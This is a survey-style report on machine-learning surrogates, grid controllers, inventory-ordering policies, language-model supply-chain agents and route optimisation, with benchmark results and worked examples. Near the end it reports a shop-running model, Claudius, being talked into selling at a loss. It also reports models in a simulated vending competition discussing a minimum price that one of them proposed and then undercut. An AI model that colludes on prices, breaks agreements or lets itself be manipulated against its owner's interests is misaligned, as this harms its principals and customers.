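CANOS uses C = 0.1. Other methods raise the weight on constraints that the network keeps violating. In the two-plant example, a penalty makes 103 a worse answer than 97. The penalty doesn't increase the time each answer takes, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer will meet the constraints. A weight that is too large also pushes the network towards needlessly expensive decisions.

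Zhu and colleagues compared penalties with stronger repairs on a local network of 129 buses with 28 solar installations. The objective there was to minimise lost and wasted energy:

| Method | Feasible answers | Gap from the best objective | Added time per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 8.8% | 0.43% | None |
| Penalties in training | 69.4% | 3.19% | None |
| Penalties, then projection with a solver | 100% | 3.37% | 0.159 seconds |
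| Penalties, then projection without a solver | 100% | 3.72% | 0.007 seconds |

Projection replaces an infeasible answer with a nearby feasible one. For 103 and 47, the nearest feasible point is 100 and 50, which here is also the cheapest. On a larger grid, the nearest feasible decision usually costs somewhat more than the best one. Finding the nearest feasible decision normally takes a solver, but the search is easier than the original problem. On a 10,000-bus grid, Bhan's team needed at most 45 solver steps for 90% of cases, compared with 295 to solve the full problem from scratch. The repaired answers cost 0.57% more than the best ones. The team also proved that the projection has a single, stable result if the surrogate's answer is close enough to the right one. How close it must be depends on properties of the right answer, which an operator doesn't know in advance.

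Zhu's faster method repeatedly halves the interval between a safe point and the faulty answer. If A produces 80 MW at the safe point and 103 MW in the faulty answer, the search tries 91.5, 97.25 and 100.1, rejects the last, then tries 98.7 and continues towards 100. The result is always feasible, but the method needs a formula that gives a safe point for every level of demand. Zhu's team derived one for local networks that branch like a tree. Transmission grids contain loops, so the formula does not apply to them.

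A surrogate's answer can also be used as a starting point for an exact solver, known as a warm start. If the solver converges, the final answer satisfies the constraints to within a tiny tolerance and is at least as good as any similar decision, but most of the surrogate's speed advantage is lost. Microsoft reports that warm starts from GridSFM made the solver 1.66 times faster on average. In the outside test, with 1,000 extra training cases, they made it 1.55 times faster on the South Carolina grid and 1.12 times faster on the Texas grid, though the Texas gain could have been due to chance. Starting from the simple linear answer, which requires no neural network, worked about as well, with speedups of 1.48 and 1.17 times. Without extra training, GridSFM's starting points made the South Carolina calculations almost four times slower.

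Bhan and colleagues report much larger gains from their redesigned GridSFM, including 7.6 times fewer solver steps on a Texas grid. Their test cases were probably harder, since starting from the linear answer alone cut the steps by a factor of four. The savings from any warm start are limited, because the solver needed a median of 26 steps even when the team gave it the correct answer to confirm. It needed 69 steps when it started from GridSFM's answer and about 230 from scratch.

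Operators with thousands of cases to screen can run a surrogate on all of them, use a quick check to compute the imbalances and overloads, and recalculate only the suspect or critical cases with an exact solver. IBM Research recommends this for GENCO. It keeps most of the surrogate's speed if few cases need recalculation. The check can detect a broken constraint, but not whether a cheaper feasible dispatch exists.

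Proved bounds, such as the ceilings that Giraud and colleagues computed, don't correct a surrogate's answer, but operators could use them to decide how much margin to leave. If engineers proved that a surrogate never exceeds its line limit by more than 5 MW, they could train it for a limit of 95 MW on the 100 MW line and repeat the proof for the retrained surrogate. The margin would cost $150 an hour in the two-plant example.

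The bounds are still too loose for this on large grids. On a 793-bus grid, training against the worst case cut the proven limit on voltage violations from 53 times the normal voltage to 0.35 times, but the worst violation in the test cases was only 0.05 times. Giraud's team concedes that 0.35 may still be too high for widespread use, and it is several times the width of a normal safety margin. The proof doesn't slow down each answer, but training took 42% longer, about 28 hours instead of 20. A bound on voltage also doesn't guarantee power balance. On the same grid, the average mismatch at individual loads was about 15%, although total supply and demand matched to within about 1.3% because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

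### Whether operators dispatch from surrogates

There is no public evidence that any grid operator sends a surrogate model's output straight to its power plants. IBM Research says GENCO is "not currently positioned as a replacement" for the established tools of real-time operation. Kemabonta's team concluded that every GridSFM prediction still needed an exact solver. Microsoft describes its larger model as suitable for production-scale grids but doesn't name any operator that uses it to dispatch plants. These accounts come from developers and researchers, not a survey of operators, so operators may have run trials they haven't published.

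Surrogates are closer to being used in planning, where engineers can check the results before anyone acts on them. Hendrik Hamann, who leads the GridFM community, is using its tools at Brookhaven National Laboratory to build GridSearch, a system meant to help connect AI data centres to the grid faster.

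## Learned controllers for power lines, voltage and batteries

A surrogate model produces one answer at a time, such as the cheapest dispatch for the next five minutes. Running a grid takes a long series of decisions, and each one affects what is possible later. If an operator switches off a line at noon, it may be unavailable when demand peaks at six. Reinforcement learning suits such problems, and since 2019 researchers have used it to train programs that reroute power and hold voltages steady, though nearly all their results come from simulators.

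### Relieving a line by switching

When a line nears its limit, an operator can pay one power plant to produce less and another to produce more, which is called redispatch. A cheaper option is switching, which changes the route that power takes through the grid. Inside a substation, lines, plants and customers connect to metal bars called busbars. Many substations have two, and the operator can move connections from one to the other.

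Suppose two lines supply a substation whose customers draw 150 MW, and the second line has twice the reactance of the first. The first then carries 100 MW and the second 50 MW. If the first line's limit is 90 MW, it is overloaded. The operator can split the substation, leaving the first line and 80 MW of demand on one busbar, and the second line and 70 MW on the other. The lines now carry 80 and 70 MW, and no power plant has changed its output. But each group of customers now depends on a single line.

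Choosing among the possible layouts is the hard part, because their number multiplies with every added substation. Even a test grid with 14 substations has 405 possible single actions, or 203 without mirror-image duplicates.

### How the training works

The standard version of this problem comes from a series of contests called "Learning to Run a Power Network", led by the French grid operator RTE. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition. Every five simulated minutes, the controller observes the flow on each line, the production and consumption at each connection point, and how long any line has been out of service. It can then rearrange a substation, switch a line, change the output of plants or do nothing. It can choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, plus 40 adjustable settings for plant output, but it may not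 use the same equipment too often.

A simulator then solves the power-flow equations and returns the new state of the grid. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, and its power moves to other lines, which may overload in turn. The run fails if any customers lose power and succeeds if the controller lasts a week (2,016 steps).

Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward:

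total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a reward an hour away keeps 89% of its value, but a reward a day away keeps less than 6%. Training with these settings therefore gives little weight to preparing for the next day's peak.

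Simple rewards can work better than elaborate ones. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared six rewards on the 14-substation grid, in runs of up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days. With a reward based only on whether the grid survived, runs lasted 7,937 steps on average, compared with 4,484 for a reward that combined several goals. A controller given only data on how heavily each line was loaded also learned faster than one given every measurement. But a survival reward gives no credit for saving money. In the 2020 contest, teams could earn up to 20 of the 100 points by reducing energy losses, and none earned any.

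An untrained policy can't practise on a live grid, so the contests use Grid2Op, an open-source simulator described in *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020). Contestants could train on thousands of simulated years.

### What the contests showed

The first contest, in 2019, used the 14-substation grid. The winner used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each action. In 2020 the organisers moved to a standard 118-substation grid and split the contest into two tracks. In one, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. In the other, controllers faced unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional power. A controller scored 0 if it did no better than one that never acted, and 80 if it completed every week.

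A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 and 51.06 points. It cut the list of actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network with an evolutionary method, which makes random changes to the network and keeps those that improve the result. The runner-up in the renewables track, with 49.32 points, used no learning. It simulated 200 promising switching actions and used the results to choose one. All the learned controllers in the top ten also simulated their preferred actions before choosing one, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from learning.

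The 2021 contest required controllers to warn a human operator when they were likely to fail. To discourage false warnings, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, gave each controller an "attention budget" of at most three points. Each warning used one point, and the budget refilled at 1.5 points a day. A warning counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the failure. The two best controllers each completed 16 of 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning in five of its eight failures, and the runner-up in four.

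A program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games, won the 2022 contest by searching through sequences of actions before choosing one. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (Manczak, Viebahn and van Hoof, 2023) noted that the best controllers still failed in more than 30% of the contests' test scenarios, and that many entries relied on lists of layouts chosen by hand for a particular contest.

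### Results from 2025 and 2026

The problem is now close to solved on the small grid. Zetto's best controller, also based on AlphaZero, kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of the 28 days, compared with 91.8% for a strong controller that didn't plan ahead and 10.5% for doing nothing. Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020), in *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, had already completed 965 of 1,000 week-long scenarios on the same grid.

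The 118-substation grid is much harder to control. In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, Hassouna, Holzhüter and colleagues (2025) scored an average of 44.4 on the 2022 contest's test scenarios, where completing every week would again earn 80. The median run lasted four and a half days out of seven, compared with 19 hours when no action was taken. Their controller used only switching, so its score isn't directly comparable with those of contestants that could also adjust power plants.

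Hassouna's team used imitation learning, in which a program learns from examples of good decisions instead of from rewards. The examples came from a simple search program that simulated every action and chose the one that left the busiest line least loaded. Ordinary imitation learning would mark that action as right and all the others as wrong, even if it left the busiest line 85% loaded and the next best action left it 86% loaded. The team instead scored every action by its simulated result, so in this example the best action's score would be only 2.7 times the runner-up's. The trained program learned which actions were generally useful and beat the search program, which scored 37.9. It also beat two earlier reinforcement-learning controllers, the better of which scored 41.8 after the team fixed a software fault that had blocked some of its actions.

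The finished controller still used simulation. Whenever a line passed 90% of its limit, the neural network ranked 2,030 actions, and the program simulated the top-ranked ones before using any. The researchers describe the controller as decision support for human operators. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark designed with several grid operators, concludes that existing reinforcement-learning methods struggle with the long time horizons and hard physical limits of real grids.

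### What operators use instead

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses the advisory tool GridOptions. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025), even simple plans from the tool could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. Two of the three researchers work at TenneT, so this is the operator's own assessment.

GridOptions uses fast load-flow calculations, not a learned policy, to screen possible layouts. The calculations work out how much power each line would carry, but they still take long enough that operators can use the tool only for the next day's plan. It also covers only eight substations. Its developers have proposed using machine learning to speed it up.

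Before operators adopt a new layout, engineers must also check what would happen in a short circuit and whether the grid would remain stable after a sudden disturbance. Bastianel, Ergun and Roald (2026), in *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations*, therefore suggest studying a few good layouts in advance, so that operators don't have to use untested ones. They calculated the best layouts for two pairs of substations under 365 combinations of wind and demand, and kept the four that came up most often for each pair. Choosing among these reduced generation costs slightly, by up to 0.147% on a 118-bus test grid. At that rate, a grid that spends $10 million a day on generation would save at most $14,700 a day.

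### Grid Mind and voltage control in China

Voltage control is an easier problem for a learned policy, because one good action is often enough. Each large generator has a set-point, the target voltage at its terminals, and changing it raises or lowers voltages nearby. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grid Mind, a controller developed with funding from the State Grid Corporation of China. It observes voltages and power flows, then picks one of five set-points for each generator. The reward is highest when a single action brings every voltage within 5% of normal. The controller needed two actions to fix a violation in an early training example, but only one by the 5,000th example.

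The researchers tested it on simulated cases from a 14-bus grid. In their design for real operation, people would check each action before carrying it out.

*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same laboratory, used 10,433 real snapshots of the grid from the control centre in Jiangsu province, keeping 1,000 for testing. In a simulator, a reinforcement-learning controller fixed 978 of the test cases in one step. An imitation learner fixed 979 after much less training. Its examples were the successful actions of a program that tried set-points at random. Reinforcement learning is designed to plan ahead, and there is little need for that when one action solves the problem.

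Neither paper reports that the controller ever changed a setting on the real grid. The laboratory has said elsewhere that it installed a prototype in the Jiangsu control centre, and that the prototype exchanged data with the grid's management software every five minutes. That is closer to live use, but it doesn't show that generators followed the prototype's instructions or that it could act without approval.

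### Language models with and without a solver

Researchers have also begun to test large language models on grid studies. The results depend heavily on whether the model does the calculation itself or passes it to a solver. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same cases both ways. On a 118-bus grid, the models' estimates of the flow on each line were off by an average of 54 to 99 MW without a solver, depending on the model, and by about 0.002 MW with one.

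The second result is close to guaranteed, because the correct answers came from the same solver. The test measured whether the models could set up the calculation and copy the results accurately, and they could. Because a wrong flow looks as plausible in writing as a right one, Rojas's team proposes that an assistant report a number only if it comes from a trusted tool and passes a separate check.

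Even with a solver, the model still has to work out what to try. The same team built an agent on an older model, GPT-4o, and gave it 39 cases with faults such as overloaded lines. The agent could propose a change, run the solver and try again. It fully repaired 17 cases, including 8 of 13 on the smallest grid but only 3 of 13 on the largest, which had 57 buses. With one attempt and no solver, the same model repaired 3 of the 39.

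*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs of line failures. The 39-bus grid had 1,035 possible pairs, and an agent could check only 80 of them with a simplified calculation. GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average, and its results varied widely between cases. Choosing pairs at random found 8%, while checking the pairs whose lines already carried the most power found 52%. GPT-5.5 could have matched that result, because it had a tool that ranked pairs this way. The agents could also adjust power plants to reduce the danger, but none of the language models tried.

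### How a battery earns money

Grid batteries already operate with far less supervision, because a program can trade for them within limits the owner sets. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, has placed market bids on behalf of the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. The basic trade is to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive, allowing for the energy lost in charging and discharging.

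Suppose a battery returns 85% of the energy it takes in. To sell 2 MWh, it must buy 2 / 0.85 = 2.35 MWh. If it buys at $30 per megawatt-hour and sells at $90, the profit is:

2 × $90 − 2.35 × $30 = $180 − $70.59 = $109.41

Each cycle also wears the battery down. If that wear costs $20 per megawatt-hour delivered, the profit falls to about $69, and the trade is worthwhile only if the selling price is above $55.29.

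Deciding when to sell is difficult. Suppose the price is $90 at 5 p.m., and the forecast for 7 p.m. is either $200 or $50. Waiting earns more on average if the chance of the high price is above about 27%, since 0.27 × 200 + 0.73 × 50 is about 90. An optimiser makes this comparison across the whole day, within the battery's limits on charging speed and capacity. It sends offers to the market, measures the remaining charge and recalculates when new prices arrive. A learned policy can instead map recent prices and the battery's charge directly to an offer. With either method, a poor forecast can leave the battery empty when the price peaks.

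### When thousands of devices act together

One small battery barely affects the price it responds to, but a large fleet can change both the price and the load on local lines. Suppose 10,000 electric cars each need two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts, and the price drops at midnight. If every charger waits for the lower price, demand jumps by 70 MW at midnight and falls by 70 MW at 2 a.m. Spread evenly over seven hours, the same charging would need only 20 MW. Charging at midnight is the right choice for each owner, but together the cars create a new peak. If the price then rises in response and all the chargers stop, demand can swing back and forth. This herding also occurs in financial markets.

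Random delays make the jump in demand more gradual. British rules require new home chargers to wait a random time, by default up to 10 minutes, before responding to such a signal. In the example, demand would then rise by about 7 MW a minute, giving other plants time to adjust. It would still reach 70 MW, because the delays are much shorter than the charging time.

Lowering the peak itself requires coordinating the chargers under a shared limit. Rojas's team tested this with a 50-kilowatt limit, using 20 days of records from a California charging site. An optimiser stayed below the limit and left an average of 28 kilowatt-hours of requested energy undelivered each day. GPT-4o alone produced schedules with an average peak of 77 kilowatts and still left 209 kilowatt-hours undelivered. When it called the optimiser, it matched the optimiser's results exactly.

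Devices can also act together without a price signal, as happened in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. According to NERC's review, a fault on a high-voltage line, followed by repeated automatic attempts to restore the line, caused six brief disturbances in 82 seconds. Many nearby data centres had protective equipment that switched them to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept them there until someone reconnected them by hand. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid almost at once, without any instruction from grid operators.

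The equipment followed fixed rules to protect each data centre's own computers, so AI control did not cause this. But the same thing could happen in any large fleet whose members share a trigger, such as a voltage threshold, a price forecast or a faulty software update. A sudden loss of demand is dangerous because it raises both frequency and voltage. On the 50,000 MW grid in the earlier example, losing 1,500 MW of demand would make the frequency start rising at 0.225 hertz per second. The grid that serves Virginia is many times larger, so its frequency rose only slightly, but operators still had to act to bring local voltages down.

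## Deciding how much stock to order

A shop ordering stock has much the same problem as a grid operator choosing a reserve. Demand is uncertain, and running short costs a different amount from having too much. The usual solution is a formula that uses a demand forecast and those two costs. Some of the largest retailers now use learned policies instead, and researchers have begun to test language models on the same task.

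### The newsvendor rule

The simplest case is a newspaper seller, who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The same reasoning works for anything that loses its value quickly. Suppose a café buys cakes for $4 each, sells them for $10, and sells any leftovers at closing time for $2. The shortage cost is the $6 profit lost on each customer who finds no cakes left, and the surplus cost is the $2 lost on each leftover cake.

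Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q. If the café has already ordered Q cakes, one more will sell with probability 1 − F(Q) and go to waste with probability F(Q). The extra cake is worth ordering as long as:

shortage cost × (1 − F(Q)) > surplus cost × F(Q)

The best order is the one at which the two sides become equal. Rearranging gives the newsvendor rule:

F(Q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost)

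For the café this is 6/8, or 75%, so it should order enough to meet demand on three days out of four. If demand follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, it should order about 113 cakes, which is 0.67 standard deviations above the average.

Suppose the manager hates empty shelves and sets the shortage cost at $18. The rule gives 18/20, or 90%, and the order rises to about 126. This is the right order if a disappointed customer costs the café another $12 in future business. If the true shortage cost is still $6, average leftovers rise from 16 cakes a day to 27, and the combined cost of shortages and leftovers rises from about $51 a day to $59.

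Most goods keep for longer than a cake and take days or weeks to arrive. A retailer then sets a target high enough to cover demand until the next delivery, and subtracts what it already has:

order = target − stock on hand − stock on order

If the target is 350 units, with 120 on the shelf and 150 on the way, the retailer orders the remaining 80. This rule works well when customers are willing to wait for a sold-out item, but surveys cited in *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) suggest that only 15% to 23% of them are. Unpredictable delivery times make the rule even less accurate.

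### Learning to order from past sales

A conventional system forecasts demand, then applies a formula to the forecast. A learned policy can skip the forecast and map a product's history straight to an order. Madeka's team, most of them at Amazon, built one of the first such systems to reach real warehouses. Its inputs include past sales, past orders, page views, price, cost, stock on hand, stock on order and the time until the next public holiday. Its output is the number of units to buy, and its reward is sales revenue minus purchase costs.

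Training a program to manage a power grid requires a simulator of the physics, but a retailer can train one to order stock using its own past records. The researchers assumed that the size of an order doesn't affect demand for the product or competitors' prices. Under this assumption, the program can go back to a given week, place a different order and calculate what would have happened. It can also calculate how a small change in each order would have changed the total reward, which is used during training to adjust the ordering policy.

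The sales records don't show how many more customers would have bought a product after it ran out. Amazon's researchers estimated this demand from page views. If 200 people view a product while it is in stock and 20 buy it, they would estimate about 10 missed sales from 100 views while it is out of stock. Without this correction, the policy would learn to order too little of the products that sell out.

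The team trained the policy on 104 weeks of data from 80,000 products and tested it on the last 19 weeks. Starting from the same stock, it earned 79% as much as an imaginary buyer who knew the future, compared with 65% for a newsvendor policy. A simple adjustment for delivery times raised the newsvendor policy's figure to 74%, so most of the improvement didn't require learning. The simulation assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order, but real suppliers sometimes deliver less.

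The real-world trial is stronger evidence. For 26 weeks, Amazon randomly divided 10,000 products between the learned policy and its existing newsvendor system. The learned policy held about 12% less stock, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue.

### What retailers have reported since

Later systems put some of the old formula back. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Amazon, describes building known properties of good ordering rules into the neural network to improve its performance and make it easier to interpret. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where the network chooses a target and the program subtracts the stock on hand and on order. This makes it harder for a poorly trained network to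 place a large order when the warehouse is already full.

Since October 2025, the system has controlled reordering for all the products that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall site. It handles more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses, or over a million combinations of product and warehouse. In a 2024 pilot on a tenth of the imported products, goods spent 9.5 fewer days in stock, after allowing for changes in the other nine tenths. Alibaba had picked the pilot products because their stock was badly managed, and products picked at a bad moment often improve anyway. After the main rollout in April 2025, the company compared the results with a simulation of its old system. Imported goods spent one day less in stock and domestic goods two days less, with no clear change in how often products ran out. Alibaba estimates that this reduced its stock by 350 million yuan, which saves about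 13 million yuan a year in financing costs.

In September 2025 JD.com, another large Chinese retailer, ran a one-month field experiment with a neural network on 331 products, such as cakes and meat snacks. The network had first learned to imitate the decisions of an optimisation model, and reinforcement learning then refined it. According to Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ORPR*, the cost of holding stock fell by about 30% and products were in stock 2.29% more often. A month of snack sales is a narrow test, though, and doesn't show how the system copes with a change of season.

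American retailers have published less detail. Amazon says a newer forecasting model improved its long-term national forecasts for sales events by 10% and its regional forecasts for millions of popular items by 20%, but it doesn't say how it measured these improvements. If a 20% improvement means the typical error is 20% smaller, the same improvement would lower the café's order only from 113 to 111, but its average daily cost would fall from $51 to $41.

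Walmart (2025) says its Self-Healing Inventory system in Mexico has saved more than $55 million. The system detects excess stock and redirects it to stores that need it. Walmart's accounts differ on how much authority such software has, though they may describe different decisions. An executive told Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication, that the company's systems correct problems "without requiring constant manual intervention". But Walmart's *Decking the aisles with data*, an undated post about holiday stock, says the software makes recommendations and "the associate is ultimately in charge".

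### How a small change becomes a large order

A shop's supplier also has a supplier, and each of them sees only the orders it receives. Small changes in what customers buy can turn into large changes in what factories make, which economists call the bullwhip effect.

Suppose a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each keep one week's worth of stock, counting goods on order. Each assumes that next week's demand will equal this week's. Customers have been buying 10 cases a week, and then they start buying 11.

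The retailer orders 11 cases to replace what it sold, plus 1 to raise its stock from 10 to 11. The wholesaler therefore receives an order for 12. It replaces those 12 and adds 2 to its own stock, so it orders 14. The distributor orders 14 plus 4, and the factory makes 18 plus 8:

| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
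| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |

A 10% rise in sales makes the factory raise production by 160% and then shut down for a week. Each firm does its arithmetic correctly but treats a one-off order to build up stock as a lasting rise in demand, and the error grows at every stage.

People make the bullwhip effect worse by forgetting what they have already ordered. If a shop is 10 cases short and deliveries take three weeks, a manager who looks only at the shelf each week will order the missing 10 cases three times. Other causes include large batch orders, price promotions, and customers who exaggerate their orders when goods are scarce. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) describes an experiment by Croson and Donohue that removed these other causes and told every player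 how customer demand would vary. The bullwhip effect remained, partly because the players didn't fully count goods already on order.

### Language models play the beer game

That experiment used the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a chain like the one above and decide each week how much beer to order. They pay for unsold stock and for orders they can't fill on time. They can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks. In the standard version, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that.

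Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to language models. They ran each set-up 30 times and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. Older models such as GPT-4o mini incurred about twice the students' costs. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, were 77% lower.

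The averages hide large differences between identical runs. The spread in this table is the standard deviation as a share of the average:

| Model | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Customer demand was the same every time, so the differences came from the models. Orders varied little at the retailer and most at the distributor and factory, and they varied more as the weeks went on. This happened even when customers bought exactly 4 cases every week. Long's team calls this pattern the "agent bullwhip".

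Asking a model the same question many times and taking its most common answer is a standard way to remove random variation. It didn't help here, even with 100 answers per order. The researchers conclude that the models had a poor ordering policy, which overreacted to unfilled orders and neglected goods already on the way. Repeating the question mostly reproduced those errors.

Two other remedies did work. The team trained Qwen-3 4B by reinforcement learning on simulated games, which produced the last row of the table. It also tried capping each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. The cap required no training, and it cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%, and reduced its spread to 12%. But the researchers knew what customer demand would be when they set the cap, and a real firm would have to guess.

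The comparison with people has limits too. The students were not professional buyers, although earlier studies found that managers do about as well as students in this game. The beer game is also famous, so descriptions of it were probably in the models' training data. Results also vary so much that a handful of runs can rank the models incorrectly. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which tests language-model agents in a disrupted supply chain, reports variation between runs large enough to reverse conclusions about which model is better.

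### Language models run a shop

Running a shop also involves finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers who want a bargain. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, let a language model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, used the name Claudius. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said the shop could store about 30 of each product and that orders shouldn't be much larger.

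Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money running its shop. Employees talked it into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items, but Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius". A better demand forecast wouldn't have saved the shop, because products sold below cost lose money regardless of how many are ordered.

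In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools made the shop profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate it and that it ran into legal problems.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the test, which can be repeated. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a vending business for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. A model's score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000.

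In a competitive version from August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines on the same street. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average final balance of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the human estimate, because rivals share customers and push prices down. The models also discussed a minimum price, which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed and soon undercut.

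### Three reasons for a full warehouse

The remedy for a warehouse full of unsold goods depends on the cause. The software may be using the wrong costs, demand may have changed, or the firms in the supply chain may be amplifying each other's orders.

Wrong cost figures are hard to notice because the software still does exactly what its owner asked. They are also hard to avoid. Xie's team says shortage and surplus costs are difficult to quantify, partly because nobody sees the sales a shop misses. Alibaba instead scores its policy on how often products run out and how long they stay in stock. In one set of tests, it treated a one-point fall in the stockout rate as worth about two extra days in stock. Managers can change that weight, but they can't work out the right one from sales data. The stockout rate also counts a day with one disappointed customer the same as a day with a thousand. A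 measure like this can stop tracking its goal once software optimises it.

Getting the costs right doesn't help when demand no longer resembles the past. If the café's average demand falls to 60 cakes and it keeps ordering 113, it will throw away or sell off about 53 a day. Amazon Science says it was nearly impossible to foresee what COVID-19 would do to sales of clothes for staying at home. Learned policies are vulnerable to these changes because they can fit old patterns too closely. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. This lets the policy adapt, but a 90-day window can miss a whole season.

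Walmart has the opposite concern, that its software will learn too much from a freak event. Its system can "forget" an anomaly such as a snowstorm in Florida, so that stores there don't stock up on shovels the next year. Someone still has to judge whether the event was a one-off, because forgetting a permanent change in shopping habits makes the next forecast worse.

Amplification can occur even if every firm has the right cost figures and a reasonable forecast. To the factory in the four-firm example, an order for 18 cases looks like a surge in demand, and only the retailer's sales figures show that customers bought one extra case. When Long's team shared the current week's customer demand with every agent, costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped the weaker models, but the more advanced ones did worse than with the current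 figure alone.

The successful training used one shared model that learned from the experience of all four firms. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, the chain performed worse than with no training at all. Real supply chains usually consist of separate companies that don't share their costs, so a cap on orders may be more practical. But a cap that is too tight will also stop a firm from ordering more when customers really do want more.

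## Routing vehicles, robots and freight

A delivery company must choose which van carries each parcel and in what order each driver visits the customers. This is the vehicle routing problem, which George Dantzig and John Ramser first set out in 1959 for trucks delivering petrol. The objective is usually to minimise the total cost of driving, subject to constraints such as the space in each van and the hours when customers accept deliveries.

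The problem is hard because the number of possible routes grows so quickly. A driver with ten stops can start at any of the ten, continue to any of the other nine, and so on:

10 × 9 × 8 × … × 2 × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders

A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need 77 years to check every route through 20 stops. A typical driver for UPS, the American parcel company, makes 140 to 160 stops a day, and the number of ways to order 150 stops has 263 digits. Exact solvers can rule out large groups of routes without checking each one, but UPS found that they would still take too long.

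### Searching for a good route

Most practical systems find a good route rather than the best one. They start with any route and keep making small changes. For example, a depot might sit at one corner of a rectangle, 4 km by 3 km, with a customer at each of the other corners. A van that crosses the rectangle diagonally twice drives 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 16 km. If the program swaps the last two customers, the van follows the edges and drives 3 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 14 km.

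A search like this can get stuck on a route that no small change improves, even though a very different route would be much shorter. One remedy is to remove many stops at once and put them back in other places. Another is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse route in the hope of finding a better one later:

chance of accepting = e^(−extra distance / T)

The program starts with a high T and gradually lowers it. It has a 61% chance of accepting a route that is 2 km longer when T is 4 km, but only a 2% chance when T is 0.5 km.

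### ORION at UPS

UPS combined these methods in ORION (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), which is an optimiser, not a trained model. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) gives the company's own account of how ORION developed.

The first version of UPS's routing software looked for the cheapest route that met every delivery deadline. The team followed its routes by car for several months and concluded that drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have wasted time looking for parcels. The software scheduled some deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when the driver was due there to collect parcels. The maps were also inaccurate. UPS gave the team 12 months to show that the idea worked or abandon it.

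The team's solution was to add the drivers' usual routine to the objective:

cost = driving + waiting + penalties for lateness + penalties for leaving the usual order

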